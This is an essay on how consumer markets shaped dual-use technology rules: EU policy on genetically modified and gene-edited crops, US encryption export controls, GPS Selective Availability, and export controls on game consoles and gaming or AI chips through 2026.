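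The best evidence from after modified soya arrived comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, which Gaskell and colleagues used in 1996 and 1999. In the 1999 round, 16,082 people judged whether each of seven applications was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The question on medicines used insulin as its example. Respondents in every country were positive about medicines, but modified food was the least popular application everywhere except Finland.

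Gaskell sorted the answers into three common patterns. "Supporters" thought an application useful, acceptable and free of risk. "Risk-tolerant supporters" saw a risk but still backed the application, and "opponents" thought it useless, risky and wrong. He calculated his main percentages only among people who fitted one of these patterns, whom he called the "decided public". Among them, opponents of modified food rose from 39 to 53 per cent in three years, and opponents of modified medicines rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

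The rise for medicines is misleading because fewer people had a decided view in the second survey. Gaskell also reports each group as a share of everyone questioned, and the change is different in those figures. The last column below combines his two groups of supporters.

| Application | Opponents, % of decided public, 1996 → 1999 | Opponents, % of everyone, 1996 → 1999 | Both kinds of supporter, % of everyone, 1996 → 1999 |
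|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 7 → 8 | 4 → 5 | 62 → 50 |
| Medicines | 9 → 13 | 6 → 6 | 59 → 43 |
| Crops | 21 → 34 | 12 → 15 | 46 → 30 |
| Food | 39 → 53 | 20 → 24 | 32 → 21 |

The share of the population opposed to the medicines did not grow, but clear support for them fell by 16 points, as much as it did for crops. Many people seem to have moved from approval to mixed or incomplete answers. This may be mild attitude spillover from the food dispute, but it may equally be due to Dolly or to a difference in how the two surveys were run. Two surveys are too few to tell.

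Opinions also varied between countries. Among people who had made up their minds, 81 per cent of Greeks opposed modified food, compared with 53 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Dutch. Even among supporters, half agreed that modified food threatened the natural order, and 31 per cent said they dreaded it. Slovic had also measured dread of nuclear power.

The survey's questions on cloning suggest that people judged each use separately rather than reacting to the technique's name. Respondents moderately supported cloning human cells to treat patients but opposed cloning animals, even though the question described sheep whose milk would yield medicines. A medical purpose therefore did not guarantee approval.

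A Singapore survey of 1,000 adults, led by Shirley Ho of Nanyang Technological University, appears to contradict this. The university's summary, *Unfavourable attitudes toward genetically modified food predict negative feelings* (2020), reports that 305 respondents had unfavourable attitudes when asked whether modified food was appealing, fresh and nutritious. The same people tended to dislike food with nanotechnology additives, which are extremely small particles that improve flavour or shelf life. Ho calls this a spillover effect and thinks it could extend to other new food technologies.

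The survey does not prove that one opinion caused the other. Ho suggests that some people may simply reject technology in food, and so would dislike either product even if they had never heard of the other. Her result is also compatible with the European ones, because both of her products are food. Attitudes carried over between different techniques with the same use, but much less between different uses of the same technique.

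### A law based on technique

European law, by contrast, had since 1990 defined a genetically modified organism mainly by how it was made, so anyone who wanted to release or sell one needed approval, whatever it was for. This definition predated the soya, but governments changed how strictly they applied it after 1996.

From late 1998 until 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops. There was no formal ban, but several governments refused to support any approval until stricter rules existed. A new directive in 2001 limited approvals to ten years and required monitoring after sale. Laws passed in 2003 required labels on food made from modified crops, even refined oil with no detectable modified DNA. The United States, which had challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, complained that such rules had little to do with science. Torgersen agrees that labelling is not really about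 risk, but he defends it as a basis for public acceptance. He adds that when regulation considered only risk, only scientific arguments could survive a legal challenge, so people with economic or political objections had to present them as claims about danger, and no amount of safety research could then settle the argument.

The directive was drafted mainly with crops in mind, but it also covered some medicines. It did not cover insulin, which contains no living organism once purified. Some gene therapies and vaccines do contain modified viruses, so to test them on patients, companies needed permits under the rules on modified organisms as well as approval for the trial. National procedures differed, which slowed trials run in several countries at once, even though most of the public supported this medical use. In July 2020 the EU temporarily lifted the permit requirements for trials of Covid-19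 vaccines and treatments.

Gene editing raised the same problem for plants. The best-known tool, CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can change DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. Breeders had long caused random mutations by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals. The 2001 directive counted the resulting plants as genetically modified but exempted them from its rules. French farm groups asked the courts whether the exemption also covered newer methods, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it covered only methods with a long safety record. The rules therefore applied to a plant edited with CRISPR even if it had the same mutation as an exempt plant bred with radiation.

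### The 2026 regulation

The EU took eight years to change this. On 17 June 2026 it adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which covers plants made by "new genomic techniques", meaning targeted mutation and the transfer of genes between plants that could breed with each other. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

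The regulation divides the plants into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes category 1 as plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants are exempt from most of the rules on modified organisms. Plants with larger or more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Any member state may ban the cultivation of category 2 plants. Organic farmers may not use either category, but they will not lose their organic status over unavoidable traces of category 1 plants.

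A plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller or produce an insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, however small the edit. Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Weedkiller tolerance was the selling point of the 1996 soya, so the old dispute may have influenced the new text. The Brussels Times also lists edited plants already on sale or well advanced outside the EU, including low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes. The wheat would directly benefit shoppers who cannot eat gluten, whereas the soya offered shoppers no direct benefit.

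The new regulation offers less choice. Seed bags must carry the label "NGT-1", so farmers will know what they are planting, but food from category 1 plants needs no such label in shops. SAFE (2026), a consumer group, says it does not oppose the techniques themselves but insists that people have a right to know what they are buying.

Governments were also divided. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the text, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the EU (2026). On 2 September Slovakia's prime minister announced a legal challenge, Teraz.sk's *Premiér* (2026) reported. Later that month, the EU courts' website listed Slovakia's suit and another by German organic breeders, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. The second suit is probably the one described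 in *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, a report in the German newspaper taz, which says the plaintiffs are eight companies and four farming associations. They argue that counting changed DNA letters is a poor measure of risk, since a small change can have a large effect, and that pollen will spread edited genes into crops that farmers sell as free of genetic modification.

According to SAFE, Slovakia relies on the 2018 ruling to argue that edited plants count in law as genetically modified organisms and must follow the same rules. This argument looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive, which legislators are free to replace. To win, the challengers probably have to show that the regulation breaches higher law, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties. A suit does not automatically suspend the regulation, so preparations for 2028 can continue.

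### What would have happened without the soya?

The EU would probably have had a law based on technique even without the soya, since it adopted one in 1990. The 2018 ruling might have been much the same, because the earlier directive already exempted older ways of causing mutations. The soya had more effect on how strict the law became and how hard it was to relax. The halt on approvals closely followed the public reaction, and compulsory labels addressed the complaint that shoppers had no choice.

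English shoppers had lived through both the soya and the mad cow crisis, and British opinion of modified food in 1999 was slightly worse than German opinion. Yet after leaving the EU, Britain passed a law for England in 2023 that exempts similar edited plants. Defra, the British environment and food department, describes the new EU rules for category 1 as similar to this law in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), but adds that the English law also provides for edited animals. The EU still has no such provision for farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. Bad memories of modified food evidently did not prevent reform where a single parliament could decide, so the EU's delay must be at least partly due to the number of governments that had to agree, and not only to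 the soya.

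## Encryption and satellite navigation, 1983–2015

Like European law on modified organisms, American export rules on encryption long depended more on the technique than on its purpose. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s American officials classed nearly all of it as a munition, whether its users were military or commercial. Satellite navigation was also a military technology before the public could buy it. Both consumer markets grew under restrictions that the armed forces or intelligence agencies wanted. Both restrictions ended in 2000, though consumer demand played a much larger part in ending one than the other.

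### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes the export controls that developed around this trade. (Whitfield Diffie co-invented the public-key encryption used in internet commerce, and both he and Landau worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so they had a side in the dispute over these controls.) The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods and considered whether a buyer could get the same product elsewhere. The State Department licensed munitions, a category that included many harmless objects. On encryption, it listened mainly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

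A munitions licence covered a particular product for a named customer, and approval took weeks or months. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer would then buy from another country. A company selling cipher machines to a foreign ministry could work within these rules, but one selling software to strangers through shops hardly could.

When academics began to publish work on encryption in the 1970s, the US government tried to control the research. That failed when an advisory committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA. Export licences were more effective. They also held back encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, and it made it obvious to foreign customers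 that they were getting the worse product.

### What a 40-bit limit meant

Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. Strength depends largely on the length of the key, a secret string of ones and zeros. If the method itself has no flaws, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one after another. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

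In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. The table applies that speed to the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977, and to the 128-bit keys that customers around the world wanted by the late 1990s.

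| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all at the 1992 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 5,500 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

An attacker with many computers can divide the search among them, so a 56-bit key was less safe than it looks. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent under $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit DES key in less than three days. Even a billion of the 1992 computers would need nearly two million times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key.

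Even 40-bit encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, which is impossible if each message takes a month to decrypt. The 40-bit limit therefore satisfied neither side. It was also hard to infer the purpose of encryption from its strength, because encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

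### PGP, Clipper and the web browser

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but the case ended without charges or an explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, so anyone could mail the code abroad on paper, even though the government still tried to control its export on disk. PGP was too awkward for most people to use, so it is better evidence that software could get past the export controls than that the public wanted encryption.

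In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a replacement for DES with an 80-bit key and a built-in way for the government to read messages. Federal agencies would each hold part of every device's key, and investigators could combine the parts. The scheme became known as Clipper, after its chip. It was voluntary and hardly anyone bought it, so buyers decided the outcome more directly than in any other episode of the dispute.

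The web browser brought the export rules to ordinary shoppers. Netscape, the most popular browser of the mid-1990s, included encryption so that people could send card numbers to online shops. It came in a 128-bit edition for the United States and a 40-bit edition for export. A website that wanted customers using either edition had to accept both kinds of connection, so web server software came to include the weaker 40-bit encryption too.

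### From munition to retail product

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), requested by Congress, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. Critics of encryption controls had expected little from the committee of 16 experts that wrote it, because 13 members had security clearances and many had served in government.

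That November, Clinton (1996) ordered the transfer of commercial encryption, except products designed for military use, from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The change was limited, because the State Department's licensing staff also moved to Commerce and a new executive order gave the Justice Department a part in reviewing licences. In 1997 and 1998 companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery", another way for the authorities to get the keys. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* also lists special treatment in these years for stronger products exported to banks, insurers and foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

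In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely no longer matter. The resulting rule, of 14 January 2000, created a category of "retail" products, which sold widely and in large volumes or were freely available, without much customisation or support from the maker. A company had to submit such a product for a single review and could start shipping if it heard nothing within thirty days.

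Consumer use had become a legal ground for exemption. (Governments would face similar arguments about mass-market game consoles and computer chips.) The exemption left out products for protecting large communications networks, the NSA's main targets. Diffie and Landau call the rule a clever compromise but point out that it made encryption for critical infrastructure harder to sell abroad than encryption for an individual's email.

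### What changed the government's mind

Diffie and Landau regard the internet as the most visible cause, since online commerce needed encryption and the network made it almost impossible to keep software inside a country. They say that companies would have paid to make two versions of their software if American customers had cared enough about security, but customers did not. The demand for strong encryption came mainly from companies that hoped to sell to consumers online.

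Those companies were well organised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, they and privacy groups lobbied Congress for a bill to loosen the controls. Five House committees produced versions of the bill that partly contradicted one another. Its supporters never had the votes to override a presidential veto, but the administration gave way just as the bill was heading for a vote of the full House. By changing the rule itself instead of leaving it to Congress, the administration kept the power to tighten the controls again. Gore was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. When companies and privacy groups complained about the first draft of the new rule, the Commerce Department made it more generous.

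Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that the constitutional right to free speech allowed him to publish encryption code online without a licence. He won in a district court and again on appeal. The appeal court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the new rule gave the government grounds to have the case dismissed. Officials had reason to fear a defeat in the Supreme Court, but no binding judgment forced them to act.

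Foreign competition is easiest to see in the last step. In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to ECHELON, an eavesdropping network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies and that they needed strong encryption for protection. In June 2000 the EU ended its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. Within weeks, the United States removed its licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

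The armed forces also had an interest in liberalisation. The Pentagon wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies were unlikely to build strong encryption into products that they could not export. The military therefore needed the consumer market to be free of a control that existed for military reasons.

Without online shopping, the controls would probably still have loosened, but through more exceptions for banks, insurers and other customers officials could identify. Such exceptions would not have suited online shops, which cannot name their customers in advance. This is the best reason to think that consumer commerce determined the form of the 2000 rule, and probably its date, even though the pressure came more from sellers than from shoppers.

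### Weak keys in 2015

Web software kept the weak export options after the rule requiring them was gone. In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that let an attacker force some connections back to export-grade encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet for servers exposed to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) measured exposure to Logjam.

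| Servers | Exposed to FREAK, March 2015 | Exposed to Logjam, May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure websites in the top million domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure websites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | not given |
| Mail servers using the SMTP protocol | not given | 14.8% |

The export-grade public keys had 512 bits, but a public key needs far more bits than a symmetric key for the same strength. Diffie and Landau equate a public key of about 650 bits with a 64-bit symmetric key. Threatpost (2016) reported that breaking a server's 512-bit key then cost around $100.

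These percentages measure how many servers would accept the weak option, not how many attacks took place. FREAK also required a faulty browser, but versions of Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer had the fault. On 10 March the Michigan list of exposed sites still included the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The NSA's website had also been vulnerable.

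Most of the export options seem to have survived because nobody checked, unlike the standard railway gauge, which engineers keep because changing it would cost a fortune. David Adrian, one of the researchers, told Threatpost that his group had at first assumed no server still supported them. Once people knew, the share of trusted websites exposed to FREAK soon fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent, though among the top million domains it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. Consumer browsers had spread the weakness, but it would not have existed without the export control.

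### What the loss of Flight 007 changed

The Global Positioning System, or GPS, is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time and details of their orbits. A receiver that picks up at least four of them can calculate its position and correct its own clock.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. *Time* and many others have since written that President Reagan opened GPS to civilians because of the disaster.

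The Pentagon planned for civil use of GPS before the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the 1973 memo that set up the programme, in which the Deputy Secretary of Defense told its designers to consider civil users. A 1974 plan already included an unencrypted signal for them. Weeden (2025), an analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, adds that the Pentagon announced a policy of civil access in 1981 and that no record exists of any directive changing GPS policy after the shooting. But former officials recalled that colleagues later kept citing the 1983 statement as the founding commitment to civil use. The disaster drew attention to an existing plan and made it harder to abandon. Consumers had no part in this, since the first commercial handheld receiver did not appear until 1989.

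### A signal made worse on purpose

The designers of GPS expected an accuracy of about 10 metres from the military signal and 100 metres from the civil one. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference, according to the US National Academies. The Pentagon did not want an enemy to have such an accurate signal, so it added an error to the civil one, which it called Selective Availability.

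An official briefing, *GPS SA Event QAs*, explains how Selective Availability (SA) worked. The satellites broadcast clock signals and orbital data with small coded errors that authorised receivers could remove. A radio signal travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. Civilian users got a horizontal position accurate to within about 100 metres 95 per cent of the time. The errors kept changing, so users could not quickly average them out.

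This policy failed in the first major war in which American troops relied on GPS. When the United States sent forces to the Persian Gulf in 1990, it had only 550 of its standard portable military receivers, according to Scientific American. Each weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000. Soldiers who had to cross a desert without landmarks needed thousands more. The Pentagon bought civilian receivers, and because the deliberate error would have misled its own troops, it switched the error off until the war ended.

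The number of civilian receivers is uncertain. The National Academies' *GPS Applications and Requirements* puts the Pentagon's purchases at more than 10,000, while Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998) gives more than 9,000 commercial receivers in use. The Los Angeles Times' *Monrovia Firm's Unit Guides Desert Soldiers* (1990) records one order of 592 devices, the size of a mobile phone, from the Californian company Magellan at $3,500 each. Some soldiers bought their own receivers or had their parents send them, and attached them to vehicles with Velcro or tape. When the ground attack began, only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in VII Corps had a receiver, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*.

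The army's use of civilian GPS receivers in the Gulf War is a well-documented example of civilian industry supplying a war effort. It is a weaker example of consumer influence, because a $3,000 receiver for boaters and hikers was not yet a mass-market product, and the manufacturers also had professional customers. Even so, the army would have had far fewer receivers by February 1991 if it had needed to wait for purpose-built military ones.

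### Why the blurring ended

The Pentagon brought the error back after the war, and civil users found ways round it, including differential GPS, in which a fixed station at a known location measures the error and broadcasts a correction. The Department of Transportation set out to provide similar corrections by satellite to aircraft across the country. Weeden remarks that one federal agency was then running a programme to undo another's.

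By this time the leading commercial GPS firms were growing by 20 to 40 per cent a year, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, written from a military point of view, conceded that the commercial market had grown faster than anyone had predicted and had complicated decisions about who should control the system. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in the RAND Corporation study *The Global Positioning System*, warned that the United States would lose economic and diplomatic benefits if other countries came to see it as unreliable. RAND wanted free civil access guaranteed but was cautious about removing the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*.

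President Clinton's compromise policy of March 1996 promised to end Selective Availability within ten years, which gave the Pentagon time to develop ways of denying GPS to an enemy in one area without affecting the signal elsewhere. The Pentagon needed only four years, and the error stopped a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Existing receivers became more accurate without modification.

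Officials had predicted that accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* shows even better results. At a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95 per cent of readings fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. The area in which a user might be standing had shrunk by a factor of about 50. The station had a high-grade receiver that corrected for the upper atmosphere, so a cheap handset would have been less accurate.

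Civil demand led to the 1996 promise to remove the error from GPS signals, but much of that demand came from aviation officials, equipment makers and other professional users. The military's own calculations better explain why the error was removed so early. By 2000 the military had alternatives, and threat assessments mentioned in an O'Reilly textbook had concluded that removing the error would hardly affect national security. Correction signals for aircraft would in any case have made the error fairly useless over the United States. Most of the public started using GPS later, in cars and then on phones, so mass consumer use largely resulted from the decision. In 2007 the government made the decision permanent by ordering a new generation of satellites that could not add the error.

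### Serious users of a civilian signal

Weeden cites a 2019 estimate, which its authors considered very rough, that GPS had brought the United States $1.4 trillion in economic benefits. He thinks the signal's precise timing has probably been worth more than its use for positioning. Financial firms use it to time-stamp trades, and phone companies use it to keep their networks in step. Power companies use it to compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant parts of a grid.

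Consumer demand probably helps explain why finance and the power industry depend on GPS. Phones and car navigators created a huge market for small, cheap receivers, and companies that needed accurate time could then get it for very little money. Consumer demand does not explain aviation's dependence on GPS, because officials were already planning for that in the late 1970s.

Many of these users now depend on the same kind of open signals as phones do, with the same weaknesses. After an agreement between the United States and the EU in 2004, the operators of different satellite systems made their civil signals compatible and grouped them on similar frequencies. This lets a phone combine several systems to find its position faster, but it also lets someone with a jammer block all the civil signals at once without affecting the military ones. In 2024 OpsGroup, an association of people who work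 in international flight operations, found that interference was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

Some well-known techniques make receivers harder to jam or deceive. Weeden notes that American export controls restrict the sale of commercial receivers that use them.

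## Game consoles, graphics chips and hobby drones, 2000–2026

Phone sales helped make GPS receivers cheap for banks and power companies, and armies have benefited in the same way from sales of game consoles, graphics chips and hobby drones. In these cases the consumer product usually came first, and much of its influence came from making parts cheaper.

### How volume makes parts cheaper

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time a factory's total output doubled. Later researchers found similar patterns in many other products. Wright's law, as they now call it, states that unit cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of total output:

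C(n) = C(m) × (n / m)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, C(m) is the known cost of an earlier unit, and r is the share by which cost falls each time n doubles. If r is 20 per cent, b is about 0.32. Suppose the thousandth unit of a small stabilised camera costs $1,000 to make.

| Total cameras made | Cost of the latest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2,000 | $800 |
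| 4,000 | $640 |
| 10,000 | $477 |
| 100,000 | $227 |
| 1,000,000 | $108 |

If an army is the only customer and buys 10,000 cameras, even the last one costs $477. If the public has already bought a million, the army's first camera costs about $108. Its whole order adds only 1 per cent to total output and lowers the cost per camera by about a third of 1 per cent. So the army pays much less, but the maker has little reason to do what it asks.

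Wright's law links rising output to falling costs, but it does not prove that one causes the other. Falling costs may also raise output, because cheaper goods sell better. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well, because output had usually grown steadily too. The savings also apply only to parts that the consumer and military products share, so making more consumer cameras does not make warheads cheaper.

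### Export permits for the PlayStation 2

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in a month. Widescreen Review reported that the PlayStation 2 was the first game console to face controls under Japan's export law. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that the trade ministry required a special permit in early March because of the console's encryption, then added restrictions in April because it thought the components could go into weapons. The feared use was missile guidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* cites a Japanese newspaper's explanation that guidance systems and game consoles both have to process detailed images quickly.

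The controls had little effect. Company officials said they meant little more than extra paperwork, and Sony did not plan to sell the console in America or Europe until the autumn. On 18 April the ministry simplified the procedure. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*, citing the Kyodo news agency, quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as explaining, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." American officials had relaxed their rules on retail encryption three months earlier for a similar reason, although there is no sign that Japan was copying them.

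### An Air Force computer made of consoles

The armed forces did use the next console, the PlayStation 3. In 2009 the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, asked for bids to supply 2,200 of them. Its senior scientist, Richard Linderman, said in *Why Does the Air Force Want Thousands of PlayStations?* (2009) that this was a chance to "leverage the large gaming market". The laboratory wired the consoles together into a supercomputer, the Condor Cluster, which opened in December 2010. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) gives 1,760 PlayStation processors, while *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010), an Air Force article published after the opening, gives 1,716 consoles.

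Condor could do 500 trillion calculations a second. It cost about $2 million, which the laboratory put at 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an equivalent machine built from scratch, and used a tenth as much power, according to Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010). Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities* reports that the laboratory used Condor to analyse spy-plane images and search large amounts of text, and later let universities use it.

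Wright's law explains only part of the saving. Sony sold the console at a loss in its early years, expecting to earn the money back on games. The Air Force bought no games, so people who did were in effect subsidising its computer. As a minor customer, the Air Force also had little influence over Sony. In 2010 Sony released an update that removed the option to install another operating system, an option the cluster depended on. The laboratory could avoid updating its existing consoles, but it could no longer count on buying usable replacements.

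By then, a modified version of the console chip had reached a more serious military use in Roadrunner, a supercomputer that IBM built for Los Alamos to simulate nuclear weapons. In 2008 Roadrunner became the first computer to perform a thousand trillion calculations a second. But supercomputers had existed for decades without game technology, and most later ones used other chips. Consoles probably made some military computing cheaper for a few years without changing what armies could do.

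### The gaming cards behind AlexNet

Graphics chips have had a much larger effect. To draw a game, a chip must do the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings, need similar arithmetic. In 2007 the American chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made its graphics chips much easier to use for other work.

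In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, later known as AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. In that year's main image-recognition contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

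The gaming cards had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, too little for the whole network, so the researchers split the network across two cards that exchanged information only at certain layers. Within a few years most researchers in the field were using graphics chips. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply the same general method to video from military drones.

Without games, researchers would have needed another cheap source of parallel computing. In 2012 a Google team trained a large network on about 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. A rich company could therefore have managed without gaming hardware, but two students and their supervisor probably could not. Specialised AI chips would surely have appeared eventually, since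 Google was designing its own by the middle of the decade. Gaming probably brought the change forward by several years, and it left Nvidia with chips and software that many researchers already knew how to use.

### When does a gaming card need a licence?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly because AI could help China modernise its armed forces. A year later it tightened the rules and had to decide what to do about gaming cards, which use much the same technology. The main measure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is "total processing performance", or TPP. This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 242 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 242 × 8 = 1,936.

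The rule controls any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also controls weaker chips that score at least 1,600 and have a performance density of at least 5.92 points per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise assemble a supercomputer from many of them. But it exempts a chip below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres.

The exemption can put almost identical chips under different rules. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* cites the L4, an Nvidia data-centre card. The L4 scores 1,936 points on a chip of 294 square millimetres, or about 6.6 points per square millimetre, so it needs a licence, while a gaming card with the same score does not.

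| Nvidia card | Market | TPP | Controlled for China by the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Data centres | 1,936 | Yes |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Games | 1,936 | No |
| RTX 4090D | Games | 4,707 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | Yes |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 with some processing units switched off, to fit under the US export limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*, it was about 10 per cent slower at AI work and 5 per cent slower in games, but owners could recover the difference by adjusting its settings. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists it among several chips that Nvidia cut down for China.

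Like the retail exemption for encryption, this one favoured consumer products, but it had a ceiling. Under the 2023 rule, exporters of gaming chips above the ceiling could notify the government and ship after 25 days if officials did not object, provided that the buyer was not military. It is unclear how useful this route was in practice. The hardware writer Jarred Walton describes the RTX 4090 as needing a licence that officials would presumably refuse.

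An exemption based on marketing is weak because buyers decide what a card is for. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million of these cards for AI in one year. The cards cannot match the best Chinese AI chips but are useful for simpler work. Tom's Hardware describes them all as legal exports, including the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* reports that the RTX 5090 came under the controls as soon as it went on sale in 2025. Hardwareluxx is more likely to be right, since the card is more powerful than the RTX 4090 and Nvidia sells a weaker version for China. Hardwareluxx also reports that in October 2026 American prosecutors charged a man with smuggling about $300 million of Nvidia hardware to China, including RTX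 4090 and RTX 5090 cards.

The controls now affect ordinary shoppers. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) reported in August that the American retailer has asked buyers of computers with that card to sign a promise that the machine will stay in the country. No law requires this. Demand from AI companies has also raised prices for gamers, whose spending once made computing cheaper for AI researchers. The RTX 5090's official price is $1,999, but Tom's Hardware found it at only three resellers, for at least $7,199.

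### The chip rules in November 2026

The United States has since relaxed one part of its export controls and tightened another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip. Officials now decide case by case. Exporters must show that the exports will not delay chip supplies to American customers, and sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

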